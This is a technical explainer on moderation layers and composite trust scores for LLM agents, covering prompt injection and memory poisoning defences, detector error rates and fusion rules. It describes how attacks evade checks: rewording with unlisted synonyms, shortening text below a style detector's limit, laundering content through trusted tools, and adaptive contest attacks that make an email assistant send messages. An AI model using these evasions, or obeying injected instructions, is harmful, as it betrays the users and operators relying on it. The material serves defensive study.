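# Moderating the inputs and outputs of LLM agents with composite trust scores

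## What does a moderation layer do, and what is a trust score?

A moderation layer is software that inspects an AI agent's inputs and outputs. Some moderation layers run several checks on each input or output, combine the results into one number, called a composite trust score, and let the item through only if the score is high enough. These agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text one small piece, or "token", at a time by predicting what comes next. An LLM becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a mailbox or a database, and lets it choose which tool to use next until the task is done.

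Most useful tasks require an agent to read text that strangers wrote. An assistant that summarises a mailbox, for example, has to read mail that anybody could have sent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the risk of hijacking to the usual design of agents, which combines the developer's trusted instructions and outside material into one input. The model cannot reliably separate the two. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system may follow that instruction.

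This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an agent's input to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the agent will read later. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that keep instructions and data strictly separate. David C doubts that LLMs will ever get an equivalent fix, which would leave developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. In August 2026 the security nonprofit OWASP ranked prompt injection the top risk for LLM applications for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes, however, that there are still fairly few recorded incidents.

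### The checkpoints along one task

Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask where an order is, and an employee tells the agent to deal with it. The agent reads the email, looks up the order in a database, writes a reply and stores a note about the customer for next time. A moderation layer can stop and inspect an item at seven places, or checkpoints:

1. The employee's request, before the model reads it.
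2. The customer's email, which is the first text from an outsider and the obvious carrier for an injection.
3. The database query that the agent proposes, before the database runs it.
4. The database's result. An outsider may have written part of this too, for example in a field for delivery notes.
5. The reply, before it leaves the shop. It might contain another customer's address.
6. The note, before it enters the agent's long-term memory.
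7. The same note again, when the agent reads it back during a later task.

*Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers the same topics and adds messages between agents and the audit logs that agents write. It also says developers often make the mistake of checking user messages rigorously while leaving tool results, retrieved documents and memory nearly unguarded. In the shop's case, they would check the employee's messages strictly and the customer's email hardly at all.

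The last two checkpoints exist because of memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or malicious content into an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later tasks. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who control only a document that the user's assistant will process. Such a document can lead the assistant to record a false fact about the user, such as a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. That memory is still there in the next conversation, after the document is gone. Checkpoint 6 can be awkward to build because, in some systems, a separate program writes the memories in the background after the conversation, when the malicious text is already in it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that prompt injection filters only partly cover memory poisoning.

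### From signals to a decision

A signal is the result of one check on an item, such as whether it contains a suspicious phrase, the probability of attack a classifier assigns to it, or where it came from. A trust score is a number, here from 0 to 1, where higher means safer. It is composite if it uses two or more signals. Many detectors instead produce a risk score, where higher means riskier. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests detectors that return an estimated probability of attack, so a risk of 0.9 corresponds to a trust score of 0.1.

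*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha et al., 2026) describes a moderation layer built for an agent that queries health records. Before the model runs, pattern checks that take little compute look for suspicious phrases and unusual control characters, and an LLM classifier checks the request again where needed. If the request looks high-risk, the system skips it without running the model. After the model runs, an output gate checks the answer and any code the model wrote for dangerous operations, such as direct network access. An LLM can also judge whether the code is relevant to the question. Each failed check subtracts a fixed penalty from the trust score, and the system saves the agent's output to memory only if the score exceeds a threshold.

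In a made-up example, an answer starts with a score of 1.0, loses 0.3 because its code seems irrelevant to the question, and loses another 0.2 because the code opens a file. The resulting score of 0.5 lets the answer into memory if the threshold is 0.4, but not if it is 0.6.

A moderation layer can simply pass or block an item, but it can also clean it, for instance by masking personal data, or hold it for a person to review. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check for when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another route. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) inspect tool calls before they run and can give a reason when they refuse one, such as a missing parameter. The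 agent may then revise its plan and retry, up to a set limit, after which the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person. Choosing among three decisions with a single score requires two thresholds. For example, the layer might block items that score below 0.3, hold those between 0.3 and 0.7, and pass the rest.

### Counting the errors

When a moderation layer can only pass or block an item, there are four possible outcomes. The counts below come from Biswas's test of ProtectAI-v2, a small open classifier, on prompts sent to it directly. The attacks were static, meaning nobody changed them in response to the classifier. Biswas set the threshold to block about 1% of the legitimate prompts, or four prompts in this test.

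| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate prompts | 395 | 4 | 399 |
| Attacks | 144 | 119 | 263 |

The false rejection rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of legitimate items that the layer blocks, here 4 ÷ 399, or 1.0%. The miss rate is the share of attacks that it lets through, here 144 ÷ 263, or 54.8%. Each rate's denominator is the total of its own row. A single accuracy figure would combine the rows and look respectable at 78%, even though the detector missed more than half of the attacks.

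An operating point is a threshold together with the two rates it produces. A stricter threshold moves items from "passed" to "blocked" in both rows, so the miss rate falls and the false rejection rate rises. False rejections do more than annoy users, since AWS warns that overly broad filters push teams to weaken them or switch them off. Both rates also depend on the material being checked. At the same threshold, ProtectAI-v2 blocked 46% of a set of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks.

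### Missed attacks and successful attacks

An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may ignore it, refuse it or carry it out incorrectly. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For a single attempt against a filter that blocks every attack it detects, this rate equals the miss rate multiplied by the share of missed attacks that succeed.

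Biswas measured both factors for 210 static injections hidden in documents, using ProtectAI-v2 as the only defence for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The filter missed 143 injections (68%), and 38% of those worked, so 26% of all the attacks got through and succeeded. The difference between 68% and 26% arose because most of the missed injections failed against the model. The injections the filter caught worked at a similar rate when Biswas ran them against the model anyway, so the filter was not selectively catching the dangerous ones.

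The gap can be far wider when the attacker's goal takes several steps. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3-medium, and the contestants knew which defences they faced. They made about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and about half of those (180,000) went undetected. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails triggered the sending tool, and just 3,000, fewer than 1% of the emails retrieved, did so with the right recipient and content.

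The organisers also found that 19% of the detected emails (34,000 of 183,000) triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which wording that hides an attack from a detector also tends to make the attack less effective against the model. Some of the gap may come from the mix of settings in the contest, because one defence, spotlighting, detects nothing and instead marks outside text as data so that the model is less likely to obey it.

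Memory poisoning takes even more steps. Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. They used a reusable attack template that they had refined by trial and error before the test. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 trials that targeted the agent's actions. When they tested all three stages with a separate program managing the memory, the agent behaved as the attacker intended in 41% to 74% of conversation tests, depending on the model. A stored false memory is therefore a weak sign of harm, though not a negligible one with these models.

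Papers define "attack success" differently, so their figures may not be comparable. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses it to mean only that an attack evaded the detector, which this report calls a miss. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) counts only attacks that reached their objective, and found 5.6% full success in 14,560 runs of an agent. In another 21.6% of runs, the attacker's content reached the model but did not achieve even part of its aim. Grading the same runs a second way left full success almost unchanged, at 5.3%, but raised partial compliance from 2.0% to 7.3%.

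The number of tries also matters, because models answer differently from one run to the next and an attacker who fails can often try again. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### Static attacks and adaptive attackers

Repeating an attack is the simplest way to beat a defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, or probes it to find out, and revises the attack to get past it. The contestants in LLMail-Inject were adaptive. They had descriptions of the defences, received feedback on every submission and faced no penalty for failure.

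In CAISI's tests, the strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents, succeeded 11% of the time against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks aimed at that model, using some tasks for development and others for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. These tests measured the resistance of an old model rather than a filter, but the same reasoning applies to a moderation layer. A low success rate for static attacks doesn't show how often someone who studies the defence could succeed.

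### Ratings that share the name

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses "composite trust score" for a different purpose, to grade a whole agent from 0 to 100. Its software reads the record of a finished task, grades ten aspects of it, such as planning, memory and security, and takes a weighted average. If security or either of two other critical grades is 29.9 or below, the total cannot exceed 30. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1, and those on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22.6. One of the five tested models judged all five. Such a grade may help a buyer choose an agent, but it cannot block any input or output because it is calculated after the task ends.

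Other ratings describe users. Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, compute a composite score from a user's history with the system and from credentials that third parties have verified. The system moderates users with high scores less strictly, so a police officer, for instance, can get sensitive answers that it would refuse to give a stranger.

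*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores each agent on its track record in each field of work. An agent with no record starts at 0.5, and an inactive agent's score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. For high-stakes decisions, the method uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which gives agents with short records lower scores. Nine correct results out of ten give about 0.60, while ninety out of a hundred give about 0.83.

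Here, "trust score" means the score of one email, query or note when it reaches a checkpoint. The distinction between this score and a rating of a person or agent matters because a trustworthy employee can forward a poisoned email in good faith, and a well-rated agent can read it. The sender's rating can be one input to the item's score.

### The case for several checks

The argument for combining signals is that an attacker who faces only one check needs to fool only that check. Sunil and colleagues argue that an attacker who faces a pattern filter, a code inspection and an LLM judge "must simultaneously evade several independent checks to succeed".

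If three checks each miss 20% of attacks, their misses are independent, and any one of them can block an item, an attack has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of getting past all three. Combining checks also increases false rejections. If each check wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate items, also independently, the three together block about 8.7%.

The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently and that any one of them can block an item. The first assumption may not hold if the same wording gets past several checks. The second may not hold for a score that subtracts penalties, because an item can fail one check and still score above the threshold.

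LLMail-Inject tested defences separately and together against adaptive attackers, with any one defence able to block an attack. On the contest's data-theft level, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 31.8% of the teams that tried eventually beat the best single defence, an LLM judge, while 16.6% beat all the defences at once. Combining the defences roughly halved the share of teams that got through, a much smaller reduction than would be expected if the defences failed independently.

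## Which signals go into the score, and which can an attacker forge?

Many signals depend on text that the attacker wrote. Of the eight common kinds, five are based on an item's wording or a model's response to that wording. Two are based on the code an agent writes or what happens when that code runs. The eighth is provenance, a record of where content came from, which an attacker can't change by rewording the content.

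### Signals that read the text

Keyword and pattern rules look for fixed sequences of characters, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a string shaped like a password. They need very little compute because they run without a model. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the rules of an open-source tool, prompt-shield, on 8,276 static attacks from three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions and about 99% of those that tried to extract data, both of which tend to contain recognisable phrases or addresses. They caught about 37% of subtler injections, which read like ordinary requests. The rules also flagged 31.8% of the harmless requests in another collection, because routine administrative work shares verbs and nouns with attacks.

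A looser detector in the same tool measures how closely a text matches known attack sentences, counting listed synonyms as matches. It caught 19 of 20 test attacks. The synonym list is public, so Munirathinam rewrote all 20 attacks with synonyms not on it, and the detector caught none.

Likelihood and anomaly statistics measure how unusual a text is. The best known is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. Computing it takes one pass through a model, which can be small. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity on messages between agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. It caught 43% to 65% of the malicious messages from four published attacks and flagged 2% to 6% of clean messages. An attack written in fluent, ordinary prose is hard to detect this way.

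Other statistics compare an item with its surroundings. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes defences that, before storing a new memory, compare its meaning with that of other content to look for outliers. Prompt-shield has a detector that looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document. The detector needs at least 100 tokens, and when Munirathinam shortened 20 attacks below that length, detection fell from all 20 to none. It also missed all 30 injections in a set of new business documents, whose tone matched the surrounding text.

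A guard model is a language model or classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It handles rewording better than a phrase list does, and it can need little compute. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. ProtectAI-v2, the classifier in Biswas's tests, is also a guard model. Published error rates can be much lower than the ones Biswas measured, but Munirathinam attributes the lowest, such as one false positive rate of 0.5%, to test sets that closely resemble the training data.

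An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that a developer prompts to assess an item, for instance whether an answer is relevant to the question. It can consider the whole context, but it is slow. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured about two seconds per call. The quality of the judgement also depends heavily on the model. In Louck's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 caught every poisoned memory that would otherwise have led to a harmful action, while GPT-5-chat flagged nothing. Relevance is a good signal against injected instructions that have nothing to do with the task, but a poor one against an attacker who knows the task and writes something relevant.

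A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. He et al. built a similar tool that reads attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Llama-3.1-8B computes attention in 32 parallel "heads" per layer. For each message, the tool averages each head's attention to the message over all layers, then feeds the 32 averages into six small statistical models. Each one estimates the probability of one fault, such as a factual error, a contradiction or irrelevance.

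This method caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of the clean ones. An LLM judge caught 50% to 68% of the same attacks. Reading the weights adds little computation once a model has processed the message, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models online usually don't give. A developer can instead run a separate open model just to read the messages. The attacker's text still determines the numbers the probe reads, and these detection rates came from static attacks.

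### Signals that read code and behaviour

Static code analysis examines a program without running it. The output gate in Sunil and colleagues' health-records agent includes such a check. It is fast and catches code that would open a network connection or delete files, but it can miss values that the program computes only when it runs. It also can't detect a false value in an approved operation, such as a payment instruction with a thief's account number in place of the supplier's.

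Sandboxed execution runs the code or action in an isolated environment and records what happens. It takes the most time, and the environment has to resemble the real one closely enough for the action to work. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built such an environment to score their experiments. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed something on a local web server, for instance by sending an email or updating a password. A moderation layer could watch for the same events, although malicious code can stay inactive during a test run. MELON, a defence that Munirathinam describes, also observes behaviour, but it does so by running the agent's model twice and comparing the tool calls, which roughly doubles the cost of running the model.

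Attackers influence both signals only indirectly, by getting the agent to write or do something. They can't disguise a deleted file with polite wording, for example. This makes the signals harder to forge than the result of a text check, as long as the harm takes a form that the signals are designed to detect.

### Who controls what each signal reads

| Signal | What it reads | Main cost | Can an attacker forge it? |
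|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Characters in the item | Almost none | Yes, by rewording |
| Likelihood and anomaly statistics | How predictable or typical the text is | Up to one pass through a model | Yes, by writing ordinary prose |
| Guard model | The item's wording | Running a small model | Yes, by rewording |
| LLM judge | The item's meaning in context | Seconds per item | Yes, by writing something plausible and relevant |
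| Probe | A model's activations | Access to a model's internals | Yes, but the attacker has to work through the model |
| Static code analysis | Code the agent wrote | Little | Partly, by steering the agent towards code that looks harmless |
| Sandboxed execution | Effects of the code or action | A test environment and a full run | Partly, by delaying the harm or using a false value |
| Provenance | The platform's record of the source | Record-keeping throughout the system | Not by wording, but possibly by sending content through a trusted source |

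A record of earlier attempts by an item's source is also separate from the item's text, but the attacker decides how to spread those attempts out.

Text signals can miss false statements even when they catch most injected instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) took 120 questions from a public test of long-term memory and had a model write three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer to each. One exchange said that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. The exchanges contained no instructions, and nobody refined them against the defence. The defence, a screening system of pattern rules and an LLM classifier, had caught 83% of injected instructions in a separate test while flagging only 1.5% of a set of harmless sentences full of attack-like words. It refused none of the 360 false exchanges. They made up 1.2% of the memory, but Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy when answering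 from that memory fell from 85% to 30%.

Karunanidhi argues that a better text classifier wouldn't help, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. To reject the playlist claim, the checker would already need the user's playlist count. Looking things up can help with public facts, and He and colleagues send borderline factual claims to a model with web search. But this doesn't help with most of what a personal or office assistant stores, such as a user's preferences or a supplier's new bank account.

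### Capping trust by source

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies a memory that treats a report's wording as evidence of whether it is true. For each fact, the memory stores the probability of every possible value, such as 0.87 that a user works for company A and 0.08 that they work for company B. Each new report shifts these probabilities according to its reliability, a number from 0 to 1 that Gemini 2.5 Flash estimates from the wording. "Confirmed" and "definitely" raise the number, while "maybe" and "I think" lower it.

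The method works when confident speakers tend to be right. In synthetic tests with this pattern, it always identified the current value, while a memory that kept the latest report was right 67% of the time. When Singh reversed the pattern, making the true reports hesitant and the false ones confident, the method never identified the current value.

An attacker can produce that reversal deliberately. False content that Singh worded confidently received an average reliability of 0.96, while hedged wording received 0.25. Singh wrote both the false content and the rules for rating it, so the result shows that the signal can be gamed but doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed against a deployed product.

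The proposed remedy gives each channel, such as the user's own messages or web pages, a fixed trust level and sets

reliability = min(provenance, content).

The score here is the minimum of the channel's trust level and the wording score, which is one of several possible fusion rules. Confident wording therefore can't raise an item's score above its channel's level, though hesitant wording can still lower the item's score. If web pages have a trust level of 0.2, a page whose wording scores 0.96 gets 0.2.

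Singh tested the rule in a simulation without a language model. Four trusted reports first established a true value. An attacker then sent between 1 and 50 false reports over a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table gives the percentage of 400 trials in which the false value won.

| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
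| Most frequent value wins | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability from wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability capped by provenance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repetition didn't help the attacker because of how the memory updates its probabilities. If a fact has only two possible values, a report with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). At 0.2 the multiplier is 0.25, so each false report makes the false value less likely. At 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so reports change nothing. At 0.6 it is 1.5, so enough repetition will overcome any starting belief. This fits Singh's finding that the protection holds for any number of reports up to a channel trust of 0.5 and is lost above about 0.55.

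The same arithmetic also works against true reports. When Singh sent true corrections over a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy on the tests with conflicting reports fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where conflicts were rare and 21% in the noisiest tests. A shop could keep a supplier's old address indefinitely because the genuine change arrived by email.

The trust levels came from what Singh calls an oracle, meaning the experiment supplied the right level for every channel. A real system would have to work out the levels itself, and if it wrongly placed a channel at 0.6, it would have no protection from a flood of false reports through that channel. The tests were also synthetic, and the most realistic one used a simple coding assistant with a single code repository. In that test, a false web report that the project had changed databases always misled an ordinary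 memory and never misled the capped one, but the capped memory also rejected a true correction from the web.

The cap fails if the false content passes through a trusted tool. Suppose an agent trusts its search tool, and the tool returns text from an attacker's page. If the memory gives that text the tool's trust level, the attack succeeds 100% of the time. In the simulation, giving the text the low trust level of its original source brought attack success back to 0%. Singh considers this step essential to the defence but leaves building it to future work.

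### Taint tracking

Taint tracking passes a source's low trust on to everything derived from it. In the shop example, the agent's summary would inherit the low trust of the customer's email, as would the note based on the summary and any refund that relied on the note. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several systems that apply taint tracking to agents. CaMeL keeps a task's plan separate from outside data and limits how that data can influence the plan. Fides attaches labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces them as the agent runs.

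Long-term memory makes provenance harder to track because an LLM often rewrites content before storing it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, provenance is usually the first thing lost when an agent condenses several episodes into one summary. Xu and colleagues call this provenance laundering. In their example, a web page suggests resuming a workflow, and the agent then records it in memory as the user's own workflow. They had small open models from 2023 and 2024 write memories based on outside content. In one set of tasks, 96% to 100% of the memories presented that content as if the user had supplied or approved it.

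Laundering can go unnoticed if developers measure only successful attacks. With Qwen2.5-3B writing the memories, 8% of the attacks in that set led to an unauthorised action, but 99% of the memories had lost their true source.

Louck describes two further ways to launder content. A trusted tool can repeat what an attacker wrote, as in Singh's test, or the attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that it seems to have independent support. *MemLineage* (2026) presents a defense that signs every memory cryptographically and records which earlier items it came from. The system refuses a sensitive action if a memory behind the action has a strong enough link to an outside source. Louck objects that the link can disappear when the agent paraphrases the content.

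Louck's alternative is "non-malleable, origin-bound authority". When content arrives, the platform labels its source according to the channel it came through, and no later rewriting can raise its authority. Content derived from an untrusted source can drive a consequential action, such as a payment, only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. A model checker, a program that goes through every state a small formal model can reach, found no violation of this rule in 3,270 states. It found a successful attack on any defence that judges content, or that relies on a record of where content came from that paraphrasing can break.

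Louck then tested the defences with eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 68% with content scoring, 47% with ancestry records and 0% with origin-bound authority. Content scoring had stopped every direct attack, so laundering removed its whole benefit.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to content scoring, because Louck wrote the versions of the rival defences, and the content-scoring version allowed an action if even one supporting memory looked harmless. In a separate test on three models, an LLM judge that rated each memory from 0 to 100 did better than this cruder score. At a threshold that let every legitimate action through, 26% of the laundered attacks still succeeded. Getting that below 5% required blocking two-thirds of the legitimate actions.

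The 0% result follows from the rule if the labels are right. Attackers who knew the defence and wrote fake confirmations into their text failed, because the platform ignores claims in the text about the text itself. When Louck let the attacker take over two independent trusted sources, the attack success rate rose to 67%. The rule covers only actions, so a false memory can still distort an answer.

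### How provenance defences work in practice

Xu and colleagues built a similar defence, in which each claim in a memory has no more authority than its least trusted source. Reading a document requires little authority, while purchases and password changes require a value the user confirmed. On 30 synthetic attacks with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the defence cut attack success from 93% to 0%, and all 12 legitimate actions still worked. A content filter reduced attack success to 20% but blocked half of the legitimate actions. It had no effect on another 30 attacks with more indirect wording.

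These results depend on an intact record. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance data, the system treated the affected memories as untrusted. No attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions did. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding et al., 2026) uses provenance in a composite score. Its system runs on small devices and rates each memory by its expected usefulness minus its expected harm, divided by its size. With Qwen2.5-3B as the agent's model, injected memories succeeded 75% of the time without the provenance term and never with it. Even with the term, they succeeded 30% of the time if the attacker could make a memory appear to be the agent's own. Besides origin, the provenance term depends on how often a memory has reinforced itself and how much it resembles an instruction, and an attacker has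 some control over both.

Adding provenance to a score can also go wrong the way Singh's cap did with true corrections. Karunanidhi's memory system chooses which memories to retrieve using a weighted sum of several terms, mainly similarity to the question and trust in the source. Trust was 0.7 for memories from the user and 0 for those from outside. With weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, trust added 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points to the score of each user memory. An outside memory could cancel that by being 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false exchanges reused the question's wording and were 0.32 more similar to it than the true ones, so the defence made no measurable difference.

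Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the required advantage to 0.544. Accuracy under attack improved from 30% to 47.5%. But when there was no attack and the correct answers came from outside, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because outside memories could no longer outrank even loosely related ones from the user. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that come from outside, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested the idea.

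The most recent evidence on cost comes from *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), which ran six models as office assistants in November 2026. Each model received 150 planted items, such as false payment details, over simulated runs of 60 sessions. The attacks were simple and static. Motwani compared three memory setups: one with no defense, one that only showed the model a label for each memory's source, and one in which the surrounding software also enforced the labels.

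| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For four of the models, the label alone was almost enough. It had little effect on Llama 4 Maverick, as with the small open models in Xu and colleagues' tests. A developer who relies only on labels therefore depends on how cautiously the model responds to them, which may change with the next version.

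Even with no attacker present, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the assistants completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Nearly all of the drop came from facts that had legitimately arrived from outside, such as a supplier's new account. Each fact required one exchange with the user, after which the memory treated it as the user's own statement. In this workload, 15 of every 105 requests depended on such a fact for the first time. The number of exchanges therefore grows much more with the number of outside facts an agent needs than with the number of tasks it does.

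For the cautious models, showing labels without enforcing them was more disruptive than enforcing them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user when labels were shown but not enforced. The memory regularly merged entries on the same topic and gave the result their lowest trust level, so a user's answer could become untrusted and the assistant would ask again. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted entries.

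Provenance labels also made cleanup easier. After each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. With labels, this removed all the planted items from memory, but without them, 67% to 93% of the stored items remained because the agents' notes didn't record their sources. The test didn't measure how many legitimate memories also disappeared.

The few attacks that succeeded under enforcement all needed the user's approval. Motwani simulated a user who always answered questions correctly but approved one in ten false values when asked to confirm them. With a user who approved half of the false values, the attack success rate against Llama 4 Maverick rose to 15%. The rate stayed at 0% for both Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because they never proposed an untrusted value for a payment or transfer, so the user had no false values to approve.

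## How are separate signals combined into one score?

A fusion rule is the formula or model that turns several signals into one score or decision. The choice of rule matters most when the signals disagree, for example when an email has harmless wording and a plausible sender but leads the agent to write code that opens a network connection. Under some rules, the good signals can offset the bad one, while under others a single bad signal is enough to block the item.

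### Putting the signals on a common scale

Checks produce results on different scales. A pattern rule gives yes or no, a classifier gives a probability, and an anomaly statistic may have no upper limit. Adding these results directly gives the signal with the widest range most of the influence over the combined score.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) describes a scanner for the document collections that agents search. It looks for "hubs", documents built to appear in the results of many unrelated searches. One signal measures how far a document's retrieval rate lies above the median, and it exceeded 20 for planted hubs. Another measures how evenly the document's appearances are spread across topics. It can't exceed 1, so it would have little effect on a plain sum of the signals.

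The simplest remedy is to stretch or squeeze every signal to run from 0 to 1. *STARS* (2026), which rates the risk of an agent using an add-on skill, does this with

rescaled score = (raw score − low) ÷ (high − low),

where "low" and "high" are chosen percentiles of the scores on a validation set, and anything outside that range becomes 0 or 1. If low is 2 and high is 12, a raw score of 7 becomes 0.5. The developer also has to convert any risk signals into trust signals.

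Rescaling gives the signals the same range, but equal scores can still mean different things. Of the items that one check scores at 0.8, one in ten might be attacks, while for another check it might be nine in ten. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) asked LLM judges for a verdict and a level of confidence, then converted the answers to six evenly spaced risk scores. A fixed rule assigned 0.8 to "attack, medium confidence", whether or not 80% of such items were attacks.

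Calibration corrects this by adjusting each check's scores to match the frequencies observed in labelled examples. One method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. If only 60% of the items that a check scores at 0.9 are attacks, the curve maps 0.9 to 0.6. The correction holds only while new items resemble the labelled ones.

### Eight fusion rules

In this table, t₁ to tₙ are the trust signals from n checks, and T is the composite trust score. Each risk r equals 1 − t.

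| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | T = 1 − the sum of the penalties for failed checks |
| Weighted sum | T = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ, with weights that add up to 1 |
| Minimum | T = the lowest of t₁, …, tₙ |
| Product | T = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ |
| Noisy-OR | T = (1 − c₁r₁) × (1 − c₂r₂) × … × (1 − cₙrₙ), where c is each check's reliability from 0 to 1 |
| Veto | Block if any t is below that check's own limit |
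| Majority vote | Block if more than half of the checks flag the item |
| Logistic regression | T = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ and a computer fits b and the weights to labelled examples |

Several of these rules overlap. If every check has a reliability of 1, noisy-OR gives the same result as the product. A veto with the same limit for every check is equivalent to comparing the lowest score with that limit. Fixed penalties are a weighted sum of pass-or-fail results, except that the penalties don't have to add up to 1.

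Suppose four checks inspect two items. Item A is an attack that three checks miss, and its trust signals are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Item B is legitimate but mildly odd, and its signals are 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Rule | Item A (attack) | Item B (legitimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Noisy-OR, every reliability 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
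| Penalty of 0.3 for each signal below 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Votes to block, one for each signal below 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

If an item needs at least 0.7 to pass, the average lets the attack through. The minimum blocks the attack and narrowly passes item B, while the product blocks both. The product would separate the two items easily with a threshold of 0.2. A threshold that suits one rule can be useless for another, so a developer who changes the rule has to set the threshold again.

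When trust scores are multiplied together, the right threshold depends on the number of checks. If ten checks each give a score of 0.95, the average is 0.95 but the product is about 0.60. Adding an eleventh check would lower the score of nearly every item, including harmless ones.

### When good signals hide a bad one

With a weighted sum, an item can fail a check completely and still pass. If the weights add up to 1, and one check gives a trust of 0 while all the others give 1, the total is 1 minus the failed check's weight. At a threshold of 0.7, a check can therefore block such an item by itself only if its weight is above 0.3, and at most three checks can have that much weight. If there are ten equally weighted checks, an item can get 0 on three of them and 1 on the rest and still pass with a score of 0.7.

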